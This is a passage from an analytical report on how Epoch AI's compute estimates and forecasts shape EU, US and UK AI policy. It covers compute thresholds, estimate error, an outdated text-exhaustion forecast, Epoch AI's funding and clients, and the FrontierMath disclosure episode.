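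A briefing can convey uncertainty better than a footnote because an official can ask how sure the speaker is, but it leaves less evidence of what was said. The impact report doesn't give the dates or contents of the briefings, so readers cannot tell whether they influenced the Roadmap or whether Epoch AI warned anyone that fourfold growth was only a baseline. Clifford's unsourced footnote could equally have come from a conversation or a web page.

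Epoch AI's figures can also reach government reports through think tanks. In replies that Epoch AI chose to publish, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress described it as probably the organisation he cites most, and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI put it among those he cites most often. Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security said its analysis had helped him describe trends in his policy reports. Officials may take an Epoch AI figure from a think tank's report and cite only the think tank, so a search of their footnotes for "Epoch" would miss it.

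## Compute thresholds in EU and US law

British and American officials have mostly used Epoch AI's figures to describe trends or decide how large a budget should be. In the European Union (EU), training compute also helps decide which legal duties a company has. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law treats a model or its developer differently. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) call compute the most suitable measure available for picking out models that deserve a closer look, because it tends to rise with capability and risk, developers know it early, and outsiders can check it.

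Under the EU's AI Act, a company that expects to use more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train a general-purpose model must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The Act then presumes the model poses "systemic risk", meaning it could cause large-scale harm. The company must test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. It can argue that its model is an exception, but its duties continue while the Commission decides.

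The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) calls for it to designate ESM3, a protein model that took about 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

### The four main thresholds

| Law or guidance | Threshold (FLOP) | Effect | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | 10²⁶ | Developers report training plans and safety tests to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
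| EU AI Act, adopted June 2024 | 10²⁵ | Presumption of systemic risk | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| European Commission guidelines, July 2025 | 10²³ | Sign that a model is general-purpose | Not legally binding |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | 10²⁶ | Developers publish safety information and report serious incidents | In force since January 2026 |

The American order set the first compute threshold in force anywhere, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2025). It also set a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which would have covered ESM3.

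### Where the numbers came from

The evidence for Epoch AI's influence on these numbers is thin. EU negotiators settled on 10²⁵ in December 2023. TechCrunch's *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time* reports that the Commission said the threshold was meant to capture the leading models of the time, but also that lawmakers had not considered whether it would cover GPT-4 or Google's Gemini. These statements are hard to reconcile, because aiming a threshold at the leading models requires some idea of how much compute they used.

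OpenAI had not published GPT-4's compute, so any figure for it probably came from an outside estimate. Epoch AI was one possible source. Another was the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, which had published details of GPT-4's training in July 2023. The day after the deal, the legal scholar Philipp Hacker (2023) called the threshold too high because only GPT-4 and perhaps two or three other models exceeded it, citing a study by The Future Society, a nonprofit. Epoch AI may have had an indirect influence, but this evidence does not establish it.

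Epoch AI's documented role starts after the deal, when the European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), began an internal study of the new rules. Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, was a co-author. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a question-and-answer page, cites Epoch AI for the statement that training at 10²⁵ FLOP costs "tens of millions of Euros".

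That cost estimate is probably too high for newer chips. At 40% utilisation, 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million hours on H100s, which would cost $14 million at the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a later JRC study, puts the cost at about $7 million. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had already predicted that the EU would end up regulating far more companies than it expected. He noted that many companies had spent more than $10 million on a training run but very few had spent $100 million.

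The published derivation of the 10²³ threshold doesn't mention Epoch AI. The Act's preamble suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters should generally count as general-purpose, so an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) estimates the compute of eight models of roughly that size. The estimates range from 7.5 × 10²² to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, with a median of about 1.6 × 10²³.

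The choice of example models strongly affected the threshold. The consultation draft proposed 10²², according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the draft and final versions by the law firm Orrick. The Commission raised the threshold tenfold after it dropped several smaller research models, trained by universities and nonprofits, from its examples.

The highest remaining estimate, 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, looks wrong. It is for a language model with a billion parameters, and the Commission calculated it from chip-hours. By the operation-count formula, that much compute would require about 108 trillion training tokens, three times as many as any other model in the annex. The chips probably ran at far less than the 50% utilisation the Commission assumed, or the hours included other work. Correcting the estimate would not change the threshold, since five of the other seven models are clearly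 above 10²³. The Commission did not name the models, so readers can't easily compare its figures with Epoch AI's.

Erben and colleagues discuss the researcher Sara Hooker's argument that neither 10²⁵ nor 10²⁶ has a clear scientific justification. They agree that regulators need to explain their reasoning, but they don't explain how the original numbers were derived. No model in Epoch AI's data exceeded 10²⁶ until xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, a month after President Trump revoked the American order. As far as outsiders know, the order's main threshold never applied to a released model. California adopted the same number in September 2025. Lawmakers seem more likely to have copied the federal number than to have chosen it because Epoch AI's data showed Grok 3 and Grok 4 above it.

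### How many models each threshold catches

Epoch AI's influence is much clearer in counts of the models above each threshold. According to Heim and Koessler, only one model had an official figure above 10²⁵ by July 2024, and the others had only Epoch AI's estimates. By June 2025 Epoch AI had found more than 30 models above that threshold. When the Commission published its guidelines, The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general-purpose AI model or not?* used Epoch AI's data to report that at least 201 models were above 10²³ and another 126 might be.

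Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts the number of models above a given threshold. It first projects the compute of the largest training run each year from spending on hardware, the price of computing power and the length of the run. It then estimates how other models' compute will be distributed relative to the largest run, based on models since 2010 and adjusted for how many are close to the top. Finally, it projects how many notable models will be released and draws that many at random from the distribution.

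| Scenario | Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | Models above 10²⁶ by 2027 | Models above 10²⁶ by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | About 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | About 80 | 528 |

The range is wide, but even the conservative scenario has six times as many models in 2030 as in 2027. Judgement also shaped the scenarios. Epoch AI checked its assumptions against forecasts by 13 of its staff, and cut the median cost for 2030 from about $300 billion because that figure implied too much electricity demand.

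The median scenario assumes that the compute used in the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, the largest run of mid-2026 would have used about 2.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than four times the estimate for Grok 4, which was still the largest known run at that time. Either the forecast is too high, or the database is missing the newest runs and Epoch AI's current counts are too low.

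Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek built R1 by further training V3, but it warned that regulators might count such versions separately. The Commission's guidelines, published seven weeks later, use a similar definition and treat a developer's later work on a model as part of the same model. The forecast is less suitable for the 10²³ threshold, where Epoch AI thinks the true number of models could be four times its projection or more, because many of them are not notable.

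Erben and colleagues used Epoch AI's data to make an official forecast of how many models would exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Its confidence intervals for three dates from August 2025 to August 2026 range from 25 to 2,007 models. The lowest figure was already out of date, since Epoch AI had listed more than 30 such models by June 2025. The gap between the lowest and highest figures is too wide to help the Commission decide how many staff it needs.

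They nevertheless recommended raising the threshold to 10²⁶, because 10²⁵ would catch too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They want the law to single out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Epoch AI's median forecast was that about 30 models would have passed 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, so a single increase would not keep the number that low for long. They also proposed reviewing the threshold twice a year. The Commission can change the threshold, but it was still 10²⁵ in May 2026, when *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* appeared.

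The study depends heavily on Epoch AI. Epoch AI or its staff produced 16 of the study's 69 references and the data behind four of its six charts and diagrams. Sevilla is one of the study's four authors, and the lead author, Alexander Erben, commented on a draft of Epoch AI's own forecast. The JRC's editors state that the study gives the authors' opinions, not the Commission's position.

### A threefold error near the line

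An outside estimate just above a threshold is weak evidence that the model is above it. Suppose Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute at 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and gives the estimate its highest rating, Confident. With a threefold error either way, the true value could be anywhere from 4 × 10²⁴ to 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The table gives the chance that a model's training compute is really above 10²⁵ FLOP, if errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and the range for each rating covers 90% of cases, as Epoch AI intends.

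| Estimate (FLOP) | Confident (factor of 3) | Likely (factor of 10) | Speculative (factor of 31) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 61% | 55% | 53% |
| 2 × 10²⁵ | 85% | 69% | 63% |
| 3 × 10²⁵ | 95% | 78% | 70% |
| 10²⁶ | Over 99% | 95% | 86% |

If Epoch estimates that a model was trained with 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, even its best rating, Confident, means the model is only slightly more likely than not to exceed the EU's 10²⁵ threshold. A Confident estimate has to be three times the threshold to give 95% certainty that the model exceeds it. If the largest training runs grow 4.6-fold a year, a threefold error in estimated compute shifts the date at which they pass a threshold by about nine months.

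Errors in compute estimates only partly cancel out when counting models above a threshold. Small models outnumber large ones, so random errors push more models above the threshold than below it, which makes the count too high. Missing data on closed models makes the count too low, and nobody outside the companies can tell which effect is larger.

The legal result depends on the developer's own figure, which should be much more accurate than an outside estimate. The Commission accepts any method as long as the developer believes its estimate is accurate to within 30%. A company that reports just under the 10²⁵ threshold could therefore have used up to 1.3 × 10²⁵ and still be within the accuracy rule. A company whose model is just above the threshold can also argue that the model is not among the most advanced, and the Commission will consider the model's test scores and how far it exceeds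 the threshold.

### How the Commission's rules compare with Epoch AI's methods

The Commission describes the same two calculations as Epoch AI, one based on chips and time and the other on parameters and tokens. It differs from Epoch AI in the accuracy it expects and in what it counts.

| Question | Commission | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Expected accuracy | Within 30% | Within a factor of 3 at best |
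| Utilisation when unknown | 50% in its worked examples | Usually 30–50% |
| Estimates from test scores | Not described | Used for some closed models |
| Failed experiments | Excluded | Excluded |
| Private synthetic data | Included, even samples that the developer discards | Outsiders rarely have the information |

Compute estimates based on an assumed utilisation rate are barely accurate enough for a 30% margin of error. For Llama 3.1 405B, the Commission's assumed rate of 50% would give 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵, which is just outside that margin. Developers can avoid this problem by measuring utilisation themselves.

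Synthetic data, which developers produce with other AI models, could make a larger difference. If a developer generates 100 examples, keeps the best 10 and doesn't publish them, the Commission counts the compute for all 100. A developer's legal total could therefore be well above Epoch AI's estimate even if each is correct under its own rules. The Commission doesn't count the compute used to train a separate "teacher" model whose knowledge the developer transfers to a smaller one.

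Erben and colleagues, including Sevilla, had advised leaving out synthetic data that a developer could reuse for other models. They also recommended that developers calculate compute both ways and report the average, because the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average across 23 models in Epoch AI's database. The Commission followed neither recommendation. It included private synthetic data and let developers choose their method, though it says the JRC's experts informed the guidelines (European Commission, 2025).

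### What companies must now report

For the first time, a regulator can obtain compute figures directly from the companies. A notification to the Commission must give the model's estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and explain how the company calculated it. Developers of general-purpose models must also document their computing resources and energy use and give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request, according to the European Commission's answers to common questions. Developers of some open-source models are exempt. Companies can show compliance by following the EU's code of practice, which includes a standard documentation form.

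The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test models, require a company to withdraw a model from the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The public gets very little of this information. Under the EU's AI Act, companies must publish a summary of the content they used for training, but not their compute. The Commission has promised to keep the data it collects confidential. It must publish a list of models with systemic risk, but the list need not include compute figures. California's law requires developers to publish information about their models, but not the amount of compute, although a report under that law would suggest that the model was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

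For a new model on the EU market, the AI Office can have the developer's own compute figure, while everyone else has to rely on an estimate. EU regulators therefore depend less on Epoch AI than the readers of their reports do. US federal law has had no equivalent reporting requirement since the executive order was revoked.

The Commission still needs outside estimates. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the EU market before August 2025 into compliance, so official records may miss these models, probably including Grok 3 and Grok 4, until then. The records will also miss models that nobody offers in the EU, and they cannot show a trend going back to 2010. The Commission can use notifications to count the models above the threshold today, but not to forecast next year's number.

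To find companies that fail to notify, Erben and colleagues suggest inferring compute from test scores and keeping a map of large computing clusters, both of which Epoch AI has done. They would treat a gap of more than tenfold between two estimates as a sign of false reporting. A test this rough would miss a company that used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP but reported 9 × 10²⁴.

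## What can go wrong when many reports share one supplier

When several officials use the same number from Epoch AI, a mistake in it reaches all their reports. EU regulators can now compare some of Epoch AI's estimates with the companies' own figures, but most other officials can't. One example is a forecast about training text. Epoch AI has since replaced it and explained why, so readers can see who printed the old version and for how long.

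### An old estimate of the world's text

In 2022 Epoch AI estimated that there were about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text and that developers would soon have used all of it. Its paper *Will we run out of ML data?* used two methods, which gave median dates for this of early 2024 and mid-2024. The paper called its assumptions "unrealistic" because they ignored any major improvement in how efficiently models learn from data.

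Stanford HAI printed this forecast in the AI Index of April 2024. It included the margins of error but left out the remark about the assumptions, and it warned that high-quality text could run out by 2024. That same week, Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, told a reporter that Epoch AI had already adjusted its predictions and expected enough public text to remain for another five or six years (Quach, 2024, *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?*). In *Are We Running Out of Training Data?*, Palazzolo told readers of The Information, a technology news site, that the AI Index forecast that data would "likely" run out that year, although Stanford HAI had written "could".

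The replacement, *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), came out in June 2024 and put the usable stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. It projected that developers would use all of this text between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028. It gave two reasons for the change. Carefully filtered web pages had been found to train models better than books and scientific papers, which made the stock of high-quality text five times larger. Developers could also train on the same text several times with little harm, which multiplied the useful stock by another two to five.

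The estimated stock of text grew 30-fold, but the forecast date for using it up moved by only about four years, to 2028. If training datasets grow 2.5-fold a year, developers need 3.7 more years to use up 30 times as much text. Even so, 2028 is well outside the first forecast's 90% intervals, the later of which ended in 2025. Those intervals evidently didn't account for the chance that the researchers had defined "high-quality" too narrowly.

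In the February 2026 Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues repeated the outdated 2022 estimate that the public internet holds about 10 trillion (10¹³) tokens of high-quality text. A writer probably used the first version of the paper, an easy mistake because the 2024 revision replaced it under the same entry in the preprint archive. Anson Ho, who co-authored both the revision and the Safety Report, evidently didn't catch the error.

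The 2026 AI Index and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review by the American research organisation RAND of forecasts of human-level AI, both have the newer dates.

| Publication | Date | Figure | Version of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Index | April 2024 | Text could run out by 2024 | 2022 |
| Safety Report | February 2026 | 10 trillion tokens | 2022 |
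| AI Index | April 2026 | Text could run out in 2026–2032 | 2024 |
| Sarma and colleagues | April 2026 | Text could run out in 2026–2032 | 2024 |

The 2024 AI Index warns that the text available for training is nearly gone, and the 2026 Safety Report warns that training datasets are approaching the limit. The two warnings agree, but both come from a single paper, which its researchers later revised.

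Britain's competition regulator may have used the same forecast even earlier. It wrote in September 2023 that developers may soon have "fully exploited" the public stock of high-quality data, according to *CMA AI Report* (2023), a summary by the law firm Preiskel & Co. The summary doesn't give the regulator's source, so the regulator may have reached that view independently.

Epoch AI has a good defence, because it set out the old and new results side by side. O'Brien (2024), in *AI 'gold rush' for chatbot training data could run out*, reported the change for the Associated Press on the day the study appeared. The Safety Report's writers had 20 months to find the new figure. Using a different supplier does not guarantee accuracy either. Britain's science department (DSIT) took an outdated growth rate for compute from OpenAI.

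### Figures and definitions that changed

Official documents disagree about how fast training costs are growing. The Council of Economic Advisers gives 2.4- to 2.5-fold a year and the OECD gives 2.8-fold, both from Epoch AI. In September 2025, both rates were on the same Epoch AI page. The headline said costs were doubling every eight months, which is 2.8-fold a year, but the text below it gave 2.4-fold. Epoch AI had probably updated the trend in one place and not the other. The two official teams may simply have copied different lines, though readers might suspect they differed in method or opinion.

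The growth rate of training compute has changed less. By September 2025 Epoch AI's page gave 4.4-fold growth a year since 2010, slightly above its earlier figure of about fourfold. Officials who wrote "fourfold" have little to correct, but the difference matters in long projections, because 15 years of 4.4-fold growth produces about four times as much compute as 15 years of fourfold growth.

Sarma and colleagues made a larger error by writing that compute for frontier models has grown fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010. The range matches Epoch AI's interval for frontier language models since 2020, so they seem to have combined one trend's range with another's starting date. Over 15 years, sixfold growth gives more than 400 times as much compute as fourfold. Language models drafted most of the RAND text and the researchers then checked it, including every citation, but a sentence can still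 be wrong when its citation is correct. The RAND team was more careful than the OECD or the Safety Report in recording both when Epoch AI had last updated its live trends page and when the team had consulted it.

Some figures go out of date without any revision. The Safety Report's claim that research and development takes most of AI companies' compute spending came from an article about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), published seven months after the Safety Report, estimated that OpenAI had divided its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and development and running its products. The claim was therefore probably out of date for OpenAI, the only company it was based on, when the Safety Report came out.

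Counts of past models also change, as Stanford HAI warned in a footnote to its 2024 edition. That edition reported that the European Union and the United Kingdom had together overtaken China, by 25 models to 15. The world total for the year it covered has since risen by 30 models, three times that lead, so the European Union and the United Kingdom may not be ahead on current data.

Epoch AI has also changed its definition of a frontier model. In September 2025, a model counted if it was among the top ten by training compute when it was released. The *Overview* of Epoch AI's documentation still gave this rule in June 2026, but by November the main page of its model database limited the definition to the top five. If Epoch AI applies the new rule to past years, models that ranked sixth to tenth will drop out of its charts and growth rates for frontier models. The OECD and the Safety Report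 cite live pages without access dates, so a reader who follows the references may find a trend for a different group of models from the one the report described.

The November page also lists 1,000 citations as one of the tests for a notable model, while Epoch AI's documentation gives the threshold as 5,000. A user can't tell which rule produced a particular count without asking.

Epoch AI keeps a changelog for the database, but in May 2026 it had only three entries, the latest from July 2025. They cover the documentation, the table's layout and a formula for power use. One entry, from May 2025, records that Epoch AI "clarified" the rule for frontier models but doesn't give the rule. No entry records a change to a model's estimate or to a yearly total.

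Corrections to the reports themselves are rare. Stanford HAI reissued its 2026 edition with newer Epoch AI data, but only after South Korea's science ministry asked about missing models. DSIT corrected its evidence annex the same month but left the Epoch AI figures unchanged. The Safety Report's team has a better mechanism. It published two updates between its 2025 and 2026 editions because AI was advancing too fast for an annual report to keep up.

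Frequent revision is also a reason to trust Epoch AI, since it allows early mistakes to be corrected. But it also means the figures officials cite may later change. Epoch AI's licence lets anyone republish its data, so a government could solve much of this problem by publishing the spreadsheet it used with its report.

### What the data leave out

Epoch AI knows least about the newest closed models, and a quarter of the models on its list above 10²⁵ FLOP have no compute figure. Its newer data on who uses the world's AI chips have a similar weakness. Only OpenAI has disclosed its total capacity over several years, reporting 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. For other developers, Epoch AI combines company disclosures, financial filings, analysts' estimates and its own study of data centres. The table gives its results for December 2025.

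| Developer | Median estimate (million H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

The intervals for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been ahead. The intervals for Google and Meta are so wide because the companies don't reveal how they divide their chips between their AI laboratories and their other businesses. An official who quotes only the medians would be giving a ranking that the data doesn't support.

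The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. That is roughly 30% of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025, if the AI Index's total is adjusted for its incomplete final quarter. The rest presumably includes chips that serve other cloud customers, older uses such as recommending videos, and Chinese companies.

No Chinese developer is among the five. Officials need better figures for China because estimates of its AI chips are uncertain by a factor of ten. In January 2026 Epoch AI listed satellite tracking of data centres in China among the projects it could start with larger donations. It has since received $2.7 million for its data centre tracker and a much larger general grant, so a lack of money may no longer be holding the project back.

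Epoch AI also announced in January that it would put "less intense focus on non-frontier AI development". This is a sensible choice for a small staff, because the largest models matter most for safety and for the economics of AI. But the AI Index and the World Bank also depend on the smaller models, because they use the list to compare countries, many of which have no frontier developer. If the next AI Index shows fewer models from universities or small countries, readers won't know whether developers released fewer or Epoch AI searched less thoroughly.

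Coverage outside the frontier can also depend on who pays for it. Sentinel Bio gave Epoch AI $165,000 in two grants to track biological AI models, some of which interest regulators even though they use far less compute than the largest language models. Nobody appears to have made a similar grant to track models from Africa, for example.

Epoch AI still searches for new models automatically every week. It aims to add major ones within two weeks of release, and anyone can report a missing model by email. South Korea's experience suggests that reporting missing models helps, but it favours countries that already watch the list.

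### Who pays Epoch AI

Epoch AI's *Our Funding* lists nine grants from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy. They began in June 2022 and add up to $47.8 million. All the other donations with a published amount add up to $2.2 million, so Coefficient Giving has provided about 96% of the total. (The list omits donations below $70,000, and one grant has no amount.)

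Coefficient Giving also uses Epoch AI's results. Luke Muehlhauser, who runs its AI governance grants, told Epoch AI that its reports had often supplied values for an analysis of how soon advanced AI might arrive, a question that guides Coefficient Giving's AI spending. Two of the four members of Epoch AI's board in January 2026, Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson, had written well-known forecasting reports for the same funder. Davidson was also in the writing group of the 2026 Safety Report.

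Epoch AI supplements its donations with paid work. Many of its clients are companies whose models it measures or official bodies that publish its figures.

| Client | Paid work | Connection with official reports |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark | The Safety Report gives an OpenAI model's score on it |
| Google DeepMind | A report on AI in 2030, and model evaluations | Epoch AI estimates its models' compute |
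| xAI | An evaluation of Grok 4's mathematical ability | Two official reports use Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's cost |
| AI Index | A joint report on costs, and Data Insights | At least 24 charts in the 2026 edition credit Epoch AI |
| DSIT and the UK AI Security Institute | Consultations | Both publish Epoch AI's figures |
| EU AI Office | Consultations | It enforces the 10²⁵ threshold |
| METR | A benchmark of long software projects | It is the other main source for the Safety Report's section on 2030 |

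Investors, including Bridgewater Associates and Sequoia Capital, also pay Epoch AI for advice. Epoch AI's *Work with our experts* offers clients a retainer with answers within 24 hours. Epoch AI also invests part of its own funds in AI and semiconductor shares, so that it will have more money if AI becomes much more important.

The most plausible worry is a slight bias towards predicting growth. A company that sells AI, an investor who holds its shares and a donor who thinks advanced AI may come soon could all be pleased to read that progress will continue. The report that Google DeepMind commissioned found that the obstacles to growth through 2030 could probably be overcome. But Epoch AI had already said much the same in its 2024 study of limits to scaling. Its best-known early finding also went against such a bias, lowering the accepted growth rate of compute from more than elevenfold a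 year to about fourfold.

Epoch AI responds mainly by disclosing its donors and clients, along with six questions it asks before accepting work. One is whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it publishes, and another is whether the work will be public. It sometimes accepts work that won't be public, for example when it advises governments on sensitive subjects. Epoch AI says the data it collects for private clients can become public even when the client's report doesn't, as happened with its work for the British research funder ARIA and for Sentinel Bio.

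Epoch AI also points to its reputation, and has published ten comments that it selected from its 2025 user survey. Three came from people at Coefficient Giving, Google DeepMind and Stanford HAI, which have all paid Epoch AI. Their praise is probably sincere, as they kept using the data, but it is weak evidence of how critics see the organisation. Epoch AI's published figures are better evidence of neutrality than its testimonials, because outsiders can check the data and methods.

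### OpenAI's role in FrontierMath

Epoch AI's clearest failure of disclosure concerned FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, but Epoch AI did not say so when it announced FrontierMath in November 2024. In December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved 25.2% of the problems, when the previous best score was 2.0%. Epoch AI acknowledged OpenAI's support at about the same time, but did not explain how much of the benchmark OpenAI could see until January 2025, after a forum post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, raised the issue.

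Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained the arrangement. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the questions and answers for all but 50, and for those it would receive only the questions. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly. It asked before the November announcement but received permission only shortly before the announcement of o3.

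The contract did allow Epoch AI to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was paying, but Epoch AI admitted that it had not done so systematically. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, the forum post claimed that more than 60 mathematicians still did not know about OpenAI's role after the o3 announcement.

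OpenAI's access to the answers doesn't prove that it trained on them, but it does matter for the official reports that use the scores. The Safety Report's figure of about 25% for GPT-5 is an OpenAI model's score on a benchmark that OpenAI commissioned. Epoch AI may test any model on the problems, but it can't share them with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission, so another laboratory can't simply repeat the test. In contrast, anyone can download Epoch AI's model database.

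Epoch AI promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both publicly. OpenAI also commissioned the next set of 50 problems, and Epoch AI put 20 of them in a private holdout, raising the share held back from 17% to 40%. The episode showed that Epoch AI had once signed a contract that let a company delay the disclosure of its own involvement. The episode didn't involve compute estimates, and nothing suggests that a client has influenced one.

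### What would happen if funding fell

Epoch AI's donors other than Coefficient Giving give about $0.5 million a year on average, a tenth of what it spent in 2025. Income from clients would help, but Epoch AI doesn't publish the amount. Losing its main donor would probably force it to cut most of its staff or find another large funder.

That isn't an immediate danger. The $22.7 million grant of October 2026 would cover four and a half years at the 2025 rate of spending, but it would last less than a year and a half from the start of 2027 if spending kept growing by 70% a year, as it did in 2025.

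If Epoch AI stopped publishing, its past data would survive, since anyone may copy and continue them. New estimates would be harder to replace, because they require people who can read a technical paper, notice a missing detail and choose a reasonable value for it. Official series would break at different speeds, and the AI Index would be affected first because its sections on models and compute depend almost entirely on Epoch AI.

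Epoch AI has already deprecated the GPU cluster database behind the White House's 74 percent figure. A later Epoch AI estimate puts China's share about a third lower than the database did. Anyone who charts the two estimates together could mistake the change in method for a decline in China's share.

### The call for independent replication

Sarma and colleagues at RAND argued in April 2026 that forecasts of advanced AI need much more outside checking. They noted that a single team or individual typically builds each influential model, and that other researchers haven't systematically tried to reproduce the results, find coding errors or test different assumptions. In climate science, by contrast, large groups of experts have built competing models for decades.

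They proposed several remedies:

- Independent teams should replicate the main models and find out which assumptions affect the results most.
- Other researchers should build competing models with a different structure.
- Critics should deliberately look for scenarios in which the forecasts fail.
- Someone should keep a public record of the assumptions behind each model.

The RAND team recommended that officials use forecasts now to plan for a range of possible futures, and that they avoid relying on any single date. It did not ask them to wait for replication. It mainly criticized Biological Anchors, Cotra's 2020 model, which estimates when developers will be able to afford as much computation as the human brain performs. It was less critical of Epoch AI's trends, which it described as grounded in observable data.

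The argument still applies to Epoch AI to some extent. Its estimates also come from one small team, and outsiders have only partly checked them, mostly for models whose developers published some details. The RAND team also wrote that forecasting institutions should be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Epoch AI, which has worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, doesn't meet a strict version of that standard.

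The RAND report by Sarma and colleagues has a similar problem. It treats agreement between surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models as strong evidence that advanced AI may come sooner than experts once thought, because it considers the methods independent. But several forecasts use Epoch AI's numbers. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, for example, used Epoch AI's index of model capabilities to set the rate of software progress in his group's model. Forecasters who take part in surveys and markets may well read Epoch AI too. The report recommends more variety among forecasting methods, but it also suggests expanding Epoch AI's tracking and giving Epoch AI and similar groups steady funding. The second proposal would protect the data from a sudden loss of funding but make officials more dependent on it.

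### Possible substitutes

Officials who want to depend less on Epoch AI have four main options. The costs in the table are rough estimates, and the last one is based on Epoch AI's own first year.

| Substitute | Coverage | Main gap | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official surveys | Firms' use of AI | Training compute and model counts | Low if a statistical office already surveys the firms |
| Mandatory disclosure | Compute of individual models | Older models, and models outside the law's reach | Mostly falls on developers |
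| Commercial analysts | Prices, chips and data centres | Methods that outsiders can check | Subscriptions or contracts |
| Second public dataset | Potentially the same as Epoch AI's | No better access to company secrets | About $2 million a year for a small team |

Official surveys are the most familiar option, but they currently measure something else. Statistical offices could ask the owners of large data centres how many AI chips they have, but a national survey would miss chips abroad, and companies might refuse to answer unless required by law.

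Disclosure laws would produce the most accurate figures. The European Commission already has the power to obtain them for new models but keeps them confidential, so published reports can't use them in place of Epoch AI's. The Commission could partly solve this by publishing totals, such as the combined compute of all models reported in a year, though even these might reveal too much when only a few companies report.

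Reports already get some figures from commercial analysts. The OECD, for example, built its index of AI prices from data by the testing company Artificial Analysis, without Epoch AI. But Epoch AI uses some analysts' estimates as inputs to its own figures for chip use, so an analyst's number and Epoch AI's number may agree partly because they share the same estimate.

Stanford once had a second public dataset of its own, Ecosystem Graphs, which the 2024 AI Index used to count 149 foundation models for 2023. The dataset recorded 98 as open, 23 as available with limits and 28 as closed. It was useful for tracking access, but the Index took no compute figures from it.

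Running a new dataset wouldn't be expensive by government standards. Epoch AI's first grant was less than 0.2% of what Britain plans to spend on expanding its public AI computers. The size of that planned expansion seems to depend partly on a growth rate from Epoch AI.

A government could test the figures that matter most by paying a second team to estimate the compute of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list above 10²⁵ FLOP. The team would work from the original sources, without looking at Epoch AI's entries. Large disagreements would show which estimates depend on one person's judgement. Agreement would be harder to interpret, because for models such as GPT-4 both teams would probably have to use the same leaked numbers.
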